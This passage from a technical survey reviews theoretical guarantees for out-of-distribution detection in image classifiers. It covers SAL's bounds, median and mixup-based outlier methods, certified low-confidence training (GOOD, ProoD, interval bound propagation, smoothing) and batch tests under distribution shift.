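$$\delta(T) = \frac{\max(0,\; 1-\kappa/\alpha)}{1-T/M'}, \qquad \kappa = 0.98\,\eta^2\zeta^2 - 8\beta R^*,$$

and $M'$ is an upper limit on $\tau$. Theorem 2 states that $\delta(T)$ is zero for a suitable $\eta$ if $\zeta \ge 2.011\sqrt{8\beta R^*} + 1.011\sqrt{\alpha}$. It is also small if $\kappa$ is only slightly below $\alpha$.

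Theorem 3 concerns the final detector. Its risk here is the average loss on ID inputs plus the average loss on outliers. With more data and a cutoff below $0.9M'\min(1, \kappa/\alpha)$, this risk exceeds the lowest one that any detector of the same architecture can reach by at most

$$\frac{3.5L\,\delta(T)}{1-\delta(T)} + \frac{9(1-\alpha)L\beta R^*}{\alpha(1-\delta(T))T}$$

plus terms that shrink with $n$ and $m$. Here $L$ is the largest possible loss, and the bound holds with probability at least 89%. With the sigmoid loss that SAL uses, every wrong decision costs at least 1/2, so the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at most twice the risk.

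The formula for $\delta(T)$ cannot be right in general. Multiplying the loss by 100 makes $\zeta$ 100 times larger, which can be enough to meet the condition in Theorem 2, but with $T$ rescaled to match, the filter selects exactly the same inputs. The problem lies in the step from an average to a share. Du and colleagues prove that outliers have an average $\tau$ of at least about $\kappa/\alpha$. Since no value exceeds $M'$, the share at or below $T$ is at most

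$$\frac{1-\kappa/(\alpha M')}{1-T/M'}.$$

The printed formula leaves out the $M'$ in the numerator, so it is valid only when $M'$ is at most 1. The corrected bound is small only if the average outlier score is close to the maximum. If the maximum is 10, the average is 6 and the cutoff is 1, the filter could miss up to 44% of outliers. Theorem 3 also uses $\delta(T)$, so it needs the same correction.

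### Which of SAL's conditions a team can check

The condition on predicted labels always holds for the usual cross-entropy loss. Smoothness holds for networks with smooth activation functions and bounded parameters, but the common ReLU activation violates it because it is not differentiable at zero.

The discrepancy is defined over every parameter setting with low ID risk, but a team can measure it only for the network it has trained. Du and colleagues measured it with CIFAR-100 as ID data and photographs of textures as outliers. At 50% contamination, the discrepancy was 2.49, well above the 0.71 that the second term of Theorem 2's condition requires. They left out the first term because $R^*$ can be close to zero in very large networks, but the requirement would rise to 2.51 if $\beta R^*$ were only 0.1. Their classifiers misclassified about a quarter of CIFAR-100 test images, so a negligible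 ID risk is far from certain.

The theorems do not specify all the constants, so the required amount of data cannot be computed. The network in these experiments has about 2.2 million parameters and was trained on 25,000 labelled images, so $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 9. Unless the constants are very small, a bound of this size is uninformative, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The filter's errors can be measured in tests where the outliers are labelled. In the experiment with textures, the filter failed to select 37% of outliers at 5% contamination, 20% at 50%, and 29% when the mixture contained only outliers. The bound also falls and then rises as contamination increases. At 10% contamination, the filter failed to select 30% of outliers and wrongly selected 3.7% of ID inputs, so about a third of the candidate outliers were ID inputs. Despite these errors, the final detector missed only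 5.7% of textures, probably because the labelled ID set contains many examples similar to the wrongly selected ones.

SAL's theorems help explain when a mixture should be useful for training, but they do not give a miss rate for a particular detector. A team that knows the contamination rate can obtain one by training SAL on part of the mixture, then applying the subtraction method to the rest, together with clean examples not used in training. The 2018 theorem then applies, because it holds for any score fixed beforehand.

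### A filter based on medians

Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025), in *Medix*, replace SAL's singular vector with a median. Their filter searches for the part of the mixture whose median gradient, taken separately for each parameter, is closest to the reference gradient. Medix treats the rest as candidate outliers and trains a binary classifier on them as SAL does. The idea came from a test in which the distance between the median and the reference gradient grew steadily as they added images of house numbers to a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

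Finding the best subset exactly would take too long, so the algorithm works greedily. It computes how much the distance would fall if it removed each input alone, removes the $k$ inputs with the largest effect, and repeats until the improvement is negligible.

The theorem on wrongly discarded ID inputs covers an ideal filter instead of this algorithm. The ideal filter finds the exact best subset and knows how many ID inputs the mixture contains. The theorem also assumes that the gradients of ID inputs are sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are no more common than in a Gaussian distribution of some fixed width. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of ID inputs that the ideal filter discards is then at most

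$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \frac{2}{(1-\alpha)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

At 10% contamination, with 10,000 mixture inputs and 95% confidence, the bound is 14.5%. It follows from counting alone. The filter discards as many inputs as there are outliers, so even if every discarded input were ID, the share of ID inputs discarded could not exceed the ratio of outliers to ID inputs. A filter that discarded the same number of inputs at random would also satisfy the bound, as would one that kept every outlier. The bound alone is therefore no evidence that medians are a good way to find outliers.

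Abbas and colleagues describe SAL as the only earlier work with a formal theory of detection from unlabelled deployment data. They overlook the 2018 theorem, which is still more useful to a team that needs a numerical bound on the miss rate.

### Auxiliary outliers chosen by the developer

Many developers have no deployment data when they train a detector, but they can collect images known to be outliers, for example from the web, and train the network to give those images low scores. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies how well this training generalises to other outliers.

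The theorem bounds the share of test inputs that the detector labels wrongly, counting both ID inputs and outliers. The bound is a sum of several terms. Three are familiar from ordinary supervised learning: the training error, a measure of the network's flexibility, and a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. Another term is small when training succeeds, and another is zero if a perfect detector exists. The last term is the distribution shift error. It compares the best detector for the test data with each detector that is optimal on the ID data and auxiliary outliers, and equals the highest rate of disagreement on test inputs.

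This term can be large. A detector that flags only the kinds of outlier in the auxiliary set makes no errors on the training data. If half of all test inputs are outliers and 40% of these are of other kinds, the detector mislabels 20% of test inputs. For a flexible network, the bound therefore does not rule out a detector that misses every outlier of a kind absent from the auxiliary set.

Yao and colleagues then show that adding new classes of outlier to the auxiliary set cannot increase the distribution shift error, because fewer detectors are optimal on the larger set. The result compares two upper bounds, so the true error may still rise. The theorem is stated for any two detectors, but the argument requires that both fit their training data about equally well.

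The theory assumes that the auxiliary outliers are a subset of the real ones, which is stronger than assuming that they lie outside the ID data. The proof requires the best detector on real outliers to be optimal on the auxiliary ones too, and this may fail if some kinds of auxiliary outlier never occur in use. For example, a hospital that trains its detector with pictures of furniture as outliers gets no guarantee about badly exposed X-rays, and the network may use some of its capacity on a distinction that never comes up in use.

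Collecting more kinds of outlier is expensive, so Yao and colleagues create new ones with mixup, which averages two images pixel by pixel with random weights. Their method, diverseMix, gives more weight to whichever outlier the network currently scores as more similar to ID data. The theory assumes that a sufficiently even mixture of two classes belongs to neither of them. The mixture must also remain an outlier, which does not follow from this assumption. If ID inputs lie near 0 and outliers at −3 and 3, an even mixture of the two outliers is 0, and the detector learns to flag ID inputs. This is unlikely for photographs, because the average of two photographs looks like a double exposure.

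The experiments support the emphasis on variety. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, detection stayed about as good with fewer auxiliary images from the same 1,000 categories, but became clearly worse with the same number of images from fewer categories. Averaged over six collections of outliers, diverseMix had an FPR95 of 8.5%, compared with 12.6% for ordinary mixup. With 200 ImageNet classes as ID data, however, it missed 59.8% of the outliers most similar to those classes, slightly more than the 59.1% for an older method that trains on the auxiliary outliers without mixing.

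### Outliers of a new kind

All these guarantees cover only outliers like those in the unlabelled or auxiliary data. Suppose the subtraction method ensures that a detector catches 95% of outliers. If a new kind then makes up a fifth of all outliers and always scores like ID data, the detector catches only 76%. The failure may go unnoticed, because the detector doesn't flag inputs of the new kind.

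A similar problem can affect kinds of outlier that were in the mixture from the start, because the guarantee covers only the average miss rate over all outliers. A detector can catch 95% of outliers and still miss every example of a kind that makes up 4% of them. If some kinds are more dangerous than others, the team needs labelled examples of those kinds to measure their miss rates separately.

SAL's results show how much the match between training and test outliers matters in practice. Du and colleagues report that, with CIFAR-10 as ID data, the detector missed 0.9% of textures when the outliers in the mixture were textures. It missed 11.6% when those outliers came from a broad collection of random images instead, although it also trained for only half as long.

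Collecting a new mixture at regular intervals extends the guarantee to new kinds of outlier, but only after some of them have already passed through the system. Detectors that update themselves on a stream of inputs shorten this delay (see the section on drift). Regular collection does not help against an opponent who designs outliers to get past the current detector. Liu and colleagues exclude adversarial settings because their theorem requires outliers to come from a fixed distribution.

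## Certifying low confidence on perturbed and far-away inputs

A certificate is a computed upper bound on the classifier's confidence that holds for every input in a stated region, including adversarial ones. Confidence here means the maximum softmax probability, which is also the detection score. Some certificates cover inputs far from the training data, and others cover a small neighbourhood of a given outlier.

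### How an outlier gets high confidence

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. In each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If we multiply an input by a growing factor $\beta$, it eventually stays in one unbounded region. Suppose there are two classes, with logits $2\beta + 1$ and $\beta + 3$ in that region. The confidence is 88% at $\beta = 4$ and 99.97% at $\beta = 10$, and it approaches 100% as $\beta$ grows. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the result matters less for images than for data with no fixed range, such as some sensor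 readings.

Tiny changes to an image can also raise a classifier's confidence. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to give outliers low confidence. The classifier is unsure about a photograph of a chimpanzee but becomes overconfident after a barely visible change of at most 0.01 in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, found that changes of this size lowered a similar classifier's AUROC for detecting house numbers as outliers from 97% to 0%.

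Surviving an attack doesn't prove that a detector is robust, because a better attack may succeed. The *ATOM* detector had a near-perfect AUROC in its original tests, which allowed changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.03) per pixel value. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, Meinke and colleagues used better attacks to reduce the AUROC to between 9% and 40%, with changes a third as large.

### Low confidence far from the data

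Meinke and Hein's classifier, introduced in the first section, contains two Gaussian mixtures, one for ID data and one for auxiliary outliers. If ID inputs and outliers are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input is ID as

$$p(\text{in}\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid \text{in})}{p(x\mid \text{in}) + p(x\mid \text{out})}.$$

The final prediction is a weighted average of the classifier's own class probabilities, which get the ID weight, and equal probabilities for all classes, which get the rest. If the outlier mixture is more spread out than the ID mixture, the ID weight goes to zero far from the data. Suppose both mixtures are single Gaussians centred at 0, with standard deviations 1 (ID) and 2 (outliers). The ID weight is then 0.67 at $x = 0$ and 0.005 at $x = 4$. With ten classes, the confidence at $x = 4$ is at most about 0.104, whatever the classifier's own output.

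Gaussian mixtures are too simple to separate real photographs from similar outliers, so this method gives no useful bound near the ID data. Bitterwolf and colleagues computed its guarantees for small changes to every pixel and found them vacuous. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) replaces the density models with an extra class that provably dominates the original classes far from the data.

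### Interval bound propagation

Certificates for a small neighbourhood usually cover a box of radius $\epsilon$, which contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most $\epsilon$. Interval bound propagation works layer by layer to compute lower and upper limits for every value in the network as the input varies over the box. For a linear layer, it applies the weights to the centres of the input intervals to get the centres of the output intervals, and the absolute values of the weights to the input radii to get the output radii. For a ReLU, it applies the function to both ends of each interval.

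Consider an image with two pixels, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, and a radius of 0.1. The network has one layer of two neurons,

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_2 - x_1),$$

and its output is $g = 1 - 8h_1 - 2h_2$. For the first neuron, the centre is 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 and the radius is 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3.

| Quantity | At the image | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
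| First neuron before ReLU | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Second neuron before ReLU | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| $h_1$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| $h_2$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output $g$ | −5.8 | −8.8 | −3 |

The upper limit on $g$ combines the lowest values of $h_1$ and $h_2$, because both have negative weights. No single image in the box produces both values, so the limit is valid but loose. The true maximum is −4, at $x_1 = x_2 = 0.5$. In deep networks this looseness can build up until the limits are useless, unless training keeps them tight.

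Other techniques replace the box of possible values with a tighter shape. According to *Position* (2025), these convex relaxations usually give better bounds, but interval propagation is more general. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval propagation as central to all recent leading methods for certified training.

### GOOD: training the classifier to have low bounds

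Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, GOOD ("Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection"), trains a classifier to keep these bounds low around auxiliary outliers. For each training outlier $z$, it computes an upper limit on the difference between each pair of logits in the box around $z$. If $u(z)$ is the largest of these limits and there are $K$ classes, the confidence anywhere in the box is at most $e^{u(z)}/K$. For ten classes and $u(z) = 0.5$, this bound is 16.5%.

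With $N$ labelled ID examples and $M$ outliers, training minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x_i, y_i) + \frac{\kappa}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log\!\left(\frac{u(z_j)^2}{2}+1\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the outlier term. The logarithm keeps the second term manageable early in training, when $u$ can be extremely large. The radius and $\kappa$ also start small and grow during training.

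The auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which also contains pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. Forcing low confidence around those pictures would also lower confidence on ID images. For CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore prefer a version that applies the worst-case loss only to the 80% of each batch's outliers that have the lowest bounds. The other 20% get the same loss without perturbations.

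GOOD works only with fairly shallow networks, which limits accuracy. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train it on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%.

### ProoD: certifying a separate discriminator

ProoD ("Provable out-of-Distribution detector"), which Meinke and colleagues developed next, leaves the classifier uncertified. A second, smaller network called the discriminator estimates the probability $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ that an input is ID. The final probability of class $y$ is

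$$p(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x,\text{in})\,p(\text{in}\mid x) + \frac1K\big(1-p(\text{in}\mid x)\big),$$

where $p(y\mid x,\text{in})$ is the classifier's own output. That output cannot exceed 1, so the confidence in a box is at most

$$\frac1K + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{x'} p(\text{in}\mid x'),$$

with the maximum taken over the box. Suppose the certified ID probability is at most 0.05 and there are ten classes. The confidence is then at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, even if an attack makes the classifier completely certain.

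The discriminator's output $g$ becomes a probability through the formula $1/(1+e^{-g})$. Its training minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_{r=1}^{N}\log\!\big(1+e^{-g(x_r)}\big) + \frac1M\sum_{s=1}^{M}\log\!\big(1+e^{\bar g(z_s)}\big),$$

where $\bar g(z)$ is the upper limit on $g$ in the box around outlier $z$. The first term uses unperturbed ID images, so nothing protects them from changes that cause false alarms. In the two-pixel example, $\bar g = -3$ gives a certified ID probability of 0.047. Meinke and colleagues then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier through the joint formula, with equal class probabilities as the target for outliers.

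This training treats ID inputs and worst-case outliers as equally common, so the discriminator tends to give ID images a low ID probability as well. Adding a constant to $g$ corrects this but weakens the certificate. For CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which would raise the limit in the two-pixel example from −3 to 0. The certified ID probability would then be 0.5, and with ten classes the confidence bound would rise from 0.143 to 0.55.

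ProoD also has low confidence far from the data, because the discriminator's last layer has only negative weights. That layer's inputs come from ReLU and are never negative, so $g$ falls without limit as they grow. In the example, multiplying both pixels by $\beta$ gives $g = 1 - 6.8\beta$. The theorem requires at least one of the last layer's inputs to keep growing along the chosen direction. Meinke and colleagues found that this held in every case they checked.

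### Certified results

A guaranteed AUROC is a lower bound on the AUROC under the worst attack within the radius. It compares the confidence on unperturbed ID images with the certified upper bound on the confidence around each outlier. The table gives the results from the two original papers, which are now outdated because they date from 2020 and 2021 and use small networks.

| Method and ID data | Radius | Accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Guaranteed AUROC, by type of outlier |
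|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 98.7% | 99.4% | Clothing 78.0%, letters 3.3%, CIFAR-10 99.4% |
| GOOD, house numbers (SVHN) | 0.03 | 96.3% | 95.5% | CIFAR-100 97.3%, CIFAR-10 98.1%, classrooms 98.9% |
| GOOD (80% version), CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 90.1% | CIFAR-100 42.3%, house numbers 38.0%, classrooms 55.2% |
| ProoD, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 95.0% | 95.0% | CIFAR-100 46.1%, house numbers 53.3%, classrooms 58.3% |
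| ProoD, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 77.2% | 77.4% | CIFAR-10 17.3%, house numbers 19.7%, classrooms 22.5% |
| ProoD, nine types of animal from ImageNet | 0.01 | 97.3% | 96.3% | Flowers 57.5%, aircraft 67.4%, cars 65.7% |

ProoD's accuracy and its AUROC on unperturbed outliers were close to those of an uncertified network, which is the basis for the "almost for free" in the title. The guarantees are weak on harder data, and several entries in the table are below the 50% that random guessing gives. ProoD's low guarantees reflect real vulnerability rather than loose bounds, because attacks brought its AUROC to within 1.4 percentage points of the guaranteed value for every entry.

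ProoD's results are worse at a fixed threshold. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the certified upper limit on its miss rate is 99.9% or 100% for every type of outlier tested, and attacks achieved miss rates of at least 98.7%. The guaranteed AUROC can still be above 50%, because a confidence limit of 0.55 on outliers is below the confidence on most ID images but may be above the threshold, which depends on the least confident 5%. The discriminator alone did better with ImageNet animals as ID data, where its certified upper limits were 64% to 68% for flowers, aircraft and cars. But even without an attack it missed 51% to 59% of these outliers, while the complete detector missed at most 18.5%.

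### One outlier and its neighbourhood

Each certificate covers one tested outlier and the box around it. If a team certifies low confidence around 1,000 X-rays, the proof covers all small changes to those X-rays but does not cover new X-rays. Sampling theory can extend the result to more X-rays from the same source, as it does for guarantees averaged over a distribution of inputs. Performance on other kinds of outlier has to be tested.

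The guaranteed AUROC of GOOD's digit classifier varied widely between out-of-distribution datasets. It was 99.4% for greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs but only 3.3% for letters, which are much more like digits. Against unperturbed letters, the classifier's AUROC was 99.0%, even though it was trained without letters.

The box also excludes many ordinary changes to an image. Raising every pixel value by 0.02 brightens the image slightly but takes it outside a box of radius 0.01. Shifting or rotating the image usually changes some pixels by far more than 0.02.

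### Smoothing and limits on sensitivity

Interval bounds require special training, but randomized smoothing works with any classifier. It averages the classifier's probabilities over many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If the input changes by a distance $r$, the averaged confidence can rise by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,r/\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.12$ and $r = 0.03$, the rise is at most 0.2. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) use this bound to certify OOD detectors in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. Their certificate applies to the averaged classifier, not the original one. The certificate holds only with high probability because they estimate the average from 10,000 noisy copies per image.

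Distance here is Euclidean, so the certified region is much smaller than it sounds. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each of them by 0.01 moves the image a distance of 0.55. At that distance the smoothing bound allows confidence to rise by 3.7, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Franco and colleagues report a guaranteed AUROC of 89% under smoothing for their detector, DISTRO, with CIFAR-10 as ID data. They warn that this figure isn't comparable with those for boxes. It also isn't a true lower limit, because they assign a score of 0 to every input whose averaged confidence is 1/2 or less, and the confidence near such an input can exceed 0. Their proof would allow a valid bound there, since its limit on how much the confidence can rise doesn't depend on the starting confidence.

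DISTRO adds a diffusion model to ProoD, which removes noise from the image before the classifier processes it. In tests with CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC under attack from 64% to 83%. The guaranteed AUROC for boxes stayed at about 60%, because it still came from ProoD's discriminator.

Another approach limits a network's sensitivity by design. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) uses networks whose output never changes by more than the input does. If an outlier scores 0.3 below the threshold, no change to the input smaller than 0.3 can get it accepted. Such limits can make detection worse. In *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026), a certified version of a detector had a mean AUROC of 0.851, compared with 0.908 for the unrestricted one.

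*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) introduces ROSS, a method that aims for robustness without a certificate. ROSS computes an existing score on 25 noisy copies of the input, takes the median, and adds a bonus for high scores that vary little. In tests with CIFAR-10 as ID data, attacks changed outliers by up to 8/255 to make them look ID. Under these attacks, the AUROC of one existing score was 18% alone and 59% with ROSS. The main tests attacked the existing score, so an attack aimed at ROSS as a whole could do more damage.

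### The comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a network on attacked inputs but gives no guarantee against attacks absent from training. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, argue that certified detectors cannot compete with adversarial training at a radius of 8/255. They argue this in a short appendix without figures, and they did not test GOOD or ProoD.

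Results from the two papers nevertheless support the criticism. When attacks changed only the outliers, the adversarially trained detector of Azizmalayeri and colleagues had an average AUROC of 86% with CIFAR-10 as ID data. At the same radius, ProoD's AUROC under attack was between 31% and 53%, and its guaranteed AUROC was between 30% and 50%. The collections of outliers differed, and ProoD had been trained for a radius of only 0.01, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The 86% is only an upper limit on worst-case performance, and such a figure can fall a long way, as the earlier collapse of *ATOM* shows. When attacks also changed the ID images, which GOOD and ProoD do not try to protect, the adversarially trained detector's AUROC fell to 69%.

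Meinke and colleagues combined ProoD's discriminator with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. With CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution dataset and a perturbation radius of 0.01, the AUROC under attack was 75.6%, compared with 75.3% for the classifier alone. The guaranteed AUROC rose from zero to 14.3%. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 87.4% because the joint formula never changes which class has the highest probability.

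## Testing a whole batch before relying on a classifier

Suppose a classifier has learned to separate normal from abnormal lung scans at one hospital, and a second hospital has 1,000 unlabelled scans from a different machine. The second hospital may care more about whether the classifier will label these scans correctly than about finding every unusual one. A batch test examines all 1,000 scans and either rejects the batch or accepts it with a bound on the classifier's error. This guarantee differs from false discovery control, which limits the share of inliers among the flagged inputs. An accepted batch may still contain outliers, as long as they cause few errors.

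### Soundness and completeness

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) call this task TDS learning. The learner receives labelled training examples and an unlabelled test batch, then either rejects the batch or accepts it and returns a classifier. For a chosen error $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the learner must meet two conditions with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of both samples.

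- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, the classifier's error on the test distribution is at most $\epsilon$.
- **Completeness:** if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Soundness and completeness are useful only together, because a learner can be sound by rejecting every batch or complete by accepting every batch. If the training and test distributions differ but the classifier still works, the learner may accept or reject the batch. Soundness needs no assumption about the distribution of test inputs, but it assumes that the same rule gives the correct labels for both training and test inputs.

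The number of examples needed to test directly whether the two distributions are equal can grow exponentially with the number of features. TDS learning avoids this by checking only the differences that could affect the classifier.

### An example with two features

Suppose each scan has two features, the training inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the true boundary between normal and abnormal scans is a straight line through the origin. A classifier with a flat boundary is called a halfspace. A simplified version of the 2024 algorithm has four steps, shown here with numbers calculated for this example.

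1. Fit a line through the origin that classifies every training example correctly. With 530 examples, there is a 99% chance that every such line is within 1.8 degrees of the true one.
2. Divide this angle by 180 degrees to bound the error on the training distribution, which is at most 1%.
3. Find the inputs whose label would change if the fitted line turned by up to 1.8 degrees either way. They form the disagreement region, which consists of thin wedges along the line and holds 2% of the training distribution.
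4. Reject the batch if more than 40 of its 1,000 inputs lie in this region.

The fitted line and the true line give the same label outside the region, so the classifier mislabels at most 4% of an accepted batch. If the batch comes from the training distribution, about 20 inputs fall in the region, and the chance that more than 40 do is below one in 10,000.

The table shows three batches, each Gaussian with the same spread as the training data. The fitted line is the vertical axis.

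| Centre of the batch | Expected number in the region | Decision | Highest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the origin, as in training | 20 | Accept | 1% |
| 5 units to the right of the origin | 0 | Accept | Almost 0% |
| 5 units above the origin | 125 | Reject | 6% |

GEM, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would flag more than 99% of the second batch. The batch test accepts this batch because every plausible line labels its inputs the same way. It rejects the third batch even if the fitted line is correct, because there is no way to confirm that from the training data.

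The same uncertainty of 1.8 degrees in the direction produces a much larger disagreement region in high dimensions. With 512 features, inputs lie much farther from the origin, and the region contains 52% of the training distribution, although the classifier's error is still at most 1%. Reducing the region to 2% requires an angle of about 0.06 degrees. The training set required by the theorem therefore grows as $(d/\epsilon)^{3/2}$ for $d$ features, ignoring logarithmic factors and an unspecified constant.

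### Boundaries far from the training data

If the true boundary doesn't have to pass through the origin, it may lie so far out that all training examples have the same label. Only one training input in 3.5 million falls beyond a boundary 5 units from the origin, so a typical training set gives no information about the boundary's direction. Any input more than 5 units from the origin could then be on the other side. With 512 features, training inputs lie about 22.6 units out, so this applies to practically all of them, and a test based on the disagreement region would reject every batch.

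For this case, the algorithm compares moments, which are averages of products of features, such as $x_1^2$ or $x_1x_2^3$. If the batch's moments match the Gaussian's up to fourth order, the inputs' coordinate along any direction has an average fourth power of 3. By Markov's inequality, at most $3/5^4$, or 0.5%, of the batch lies more than 5 units from the origin in that direction. A classifier that gives every input the common label is therefore wrong on at most 0.5% of the batch, wherever the boundary is. Matching sixth-order moments lowers the limit to 0.1%.

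The full algorithm uses moments when nearly all training labels agree and the disagreement region otherwise. Checking moments takes a lot of computation when there are many features. Two features have 14 moments up to the fourth order, while 512 features have 2.9 billion.

Moment matching also works for more complicated classifiers. Suppose one polynomial is never above the true classifier, another is never below it, and their average squared difference is small on the training distribution. That squared difference is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the batch's moments match those of the training distribution, the average squared difference is also small on the batch, and a polynomial fitted to the training labels remains accurate there.

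### Assumptions and running times

The algorithms assume that the training inputs follow a known distribution or one from a known family, and that the true rule belongs to a restricted class. The table gives the main running times from the 2024 paper. "Noisy" means that no classifier in the class needs to fit all the labels.

| Class of classifiers | Training inputs | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
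| Halfspaces through the origin | Log-concave (a family that includes the Gaussian), standardized | Noisy | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | Exact | $d^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform on $\{-1,1\}^d$ | Noisy | $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ |
| Decision trees of size $s$ | Uniform on $\{-1,1\}^d$ | Noisy | $d^{O(\log(s/\epsilon))}$ |

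TDS learning is impractical for some classes because it needs too many examples. If the positive inputs can form any convex region and the training inputs are Gaussian, TDS learning to 10% error takes at least $2^{0.04d}$ training or test examples once $d$ is large. Ordinary learning without a shift is much faster.

In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) extended the method to networks that predict a number. Their test builds a set of features from the training and test inputs and checks whether the features vary and correlate in nearly the same way in both. The fastest algorithm, for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, runs in polynomial time if the training inputs are bounded and rare inputs do not dominate the averages of polynomials. For deeper networks with general activations, the running time contains a factor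 of about $2^{k\sqrt{k}\,2^{t-1}/\epsilon}$, where $k$ is the number of units in the first hidden layer and $t$ is the depth. With 100 units, a depth of 3 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the exponent is 40,000 before constants. The theory also assumes a limit on the size of the unseen test labels.

### When one rule does not fit both distributions

No batch test can detect a change in the labelling rule alone. If the second hospital's scans look the same as the first's but it swaps the labels "normal" and "abnormal", completeness requires the learner to accept the batch, and every label it predicts is wrong.

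Guarantees for noisy labels include a term $\lambda$, the smallest sum of training error and test error that any one classifier in the class can achieve. If 10% of the inputs in a batch have no correct label, like X-rays sent to an animal classifier, $\lambda$ is at least 10%. The guarantee still holds but is weak. The general moment-matching theorem bounds the error by $32\lambda + \epsilon$, so even $\lambda = 2\%$ gives a bound of 64% plus $\epsilon$.

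Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that $\lambda$ cannot in general be estimated without test labels, and tightens the part of the bound that can be measured. For each classifier $f$ in the class, take the share of test inputs on which the learner's classifier $h$ disagrees with $f$, and subtract the training error of $f$. The largest result is the shift multiaccuracy error. For the $f$ that achieves $\lambda$, the test error of $h$ is at most its disagreement with $f$ plus the test error of $f$. It follows that

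$$\text{test error of } h \le \text{shift multiaccuracy error} + \lambda.$$

The learner accepts only if the first term is at most $\epsilon$. The standard bound also adds the lowest training error in the class. If there is no shift and the best classifier has an error of 5%, $\lambda$ is 10%, so the standard bound is 15% plus $\epsilon$ and the new one is 10% plus $\epsilon$. The stricter requirement takes more computation. For halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs, Stavropoulos proves a lower bound of $d^{\Omega(1/\epsilon)}$ for algorithms that use only approximate averages over the data, a group that includes many standard training methods.

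### Why the impossibility theorems do not apply

The impossibility theorems concern detectors trained only on in-distribution (ID) examples. The batch test, by contrast, does not need to determine whether a point is an outlier. In the tiny-gap proof, a batch of outliers is one point repeated 1,000 times. If all plausible classifiers give that point the same label, the label is correct and the test can safely accept the batch. If they disagree, the whole batch lies in the disagreement region and the test rejects it.

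The learner must have access to the whole batch before it decides, and it must be allowed to decline to answer. If it always had to answer, it would have to guess on a batch where the training data don't determine any of the labels. If it fixed its decisions before seeing the batch, it would fail when an opponent found one misclassified input and repeated it, because each copy looks normal on its own and the attack can be detected only from the number of copies.

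### Rejecting single inputs

Rejecting 1,000 scans because 125 are doubtful is wasteful. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) had already shown how to use a batch to reject only some of its inputs. Their algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that the true rule belongs to a class of finite VC dimension $d$ but allows any training distribution.

1. Train a classifier $h$ that makes no errors on the training examples.
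2. Look for another classifier $c$ in the class that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which $c$ and $h$ disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

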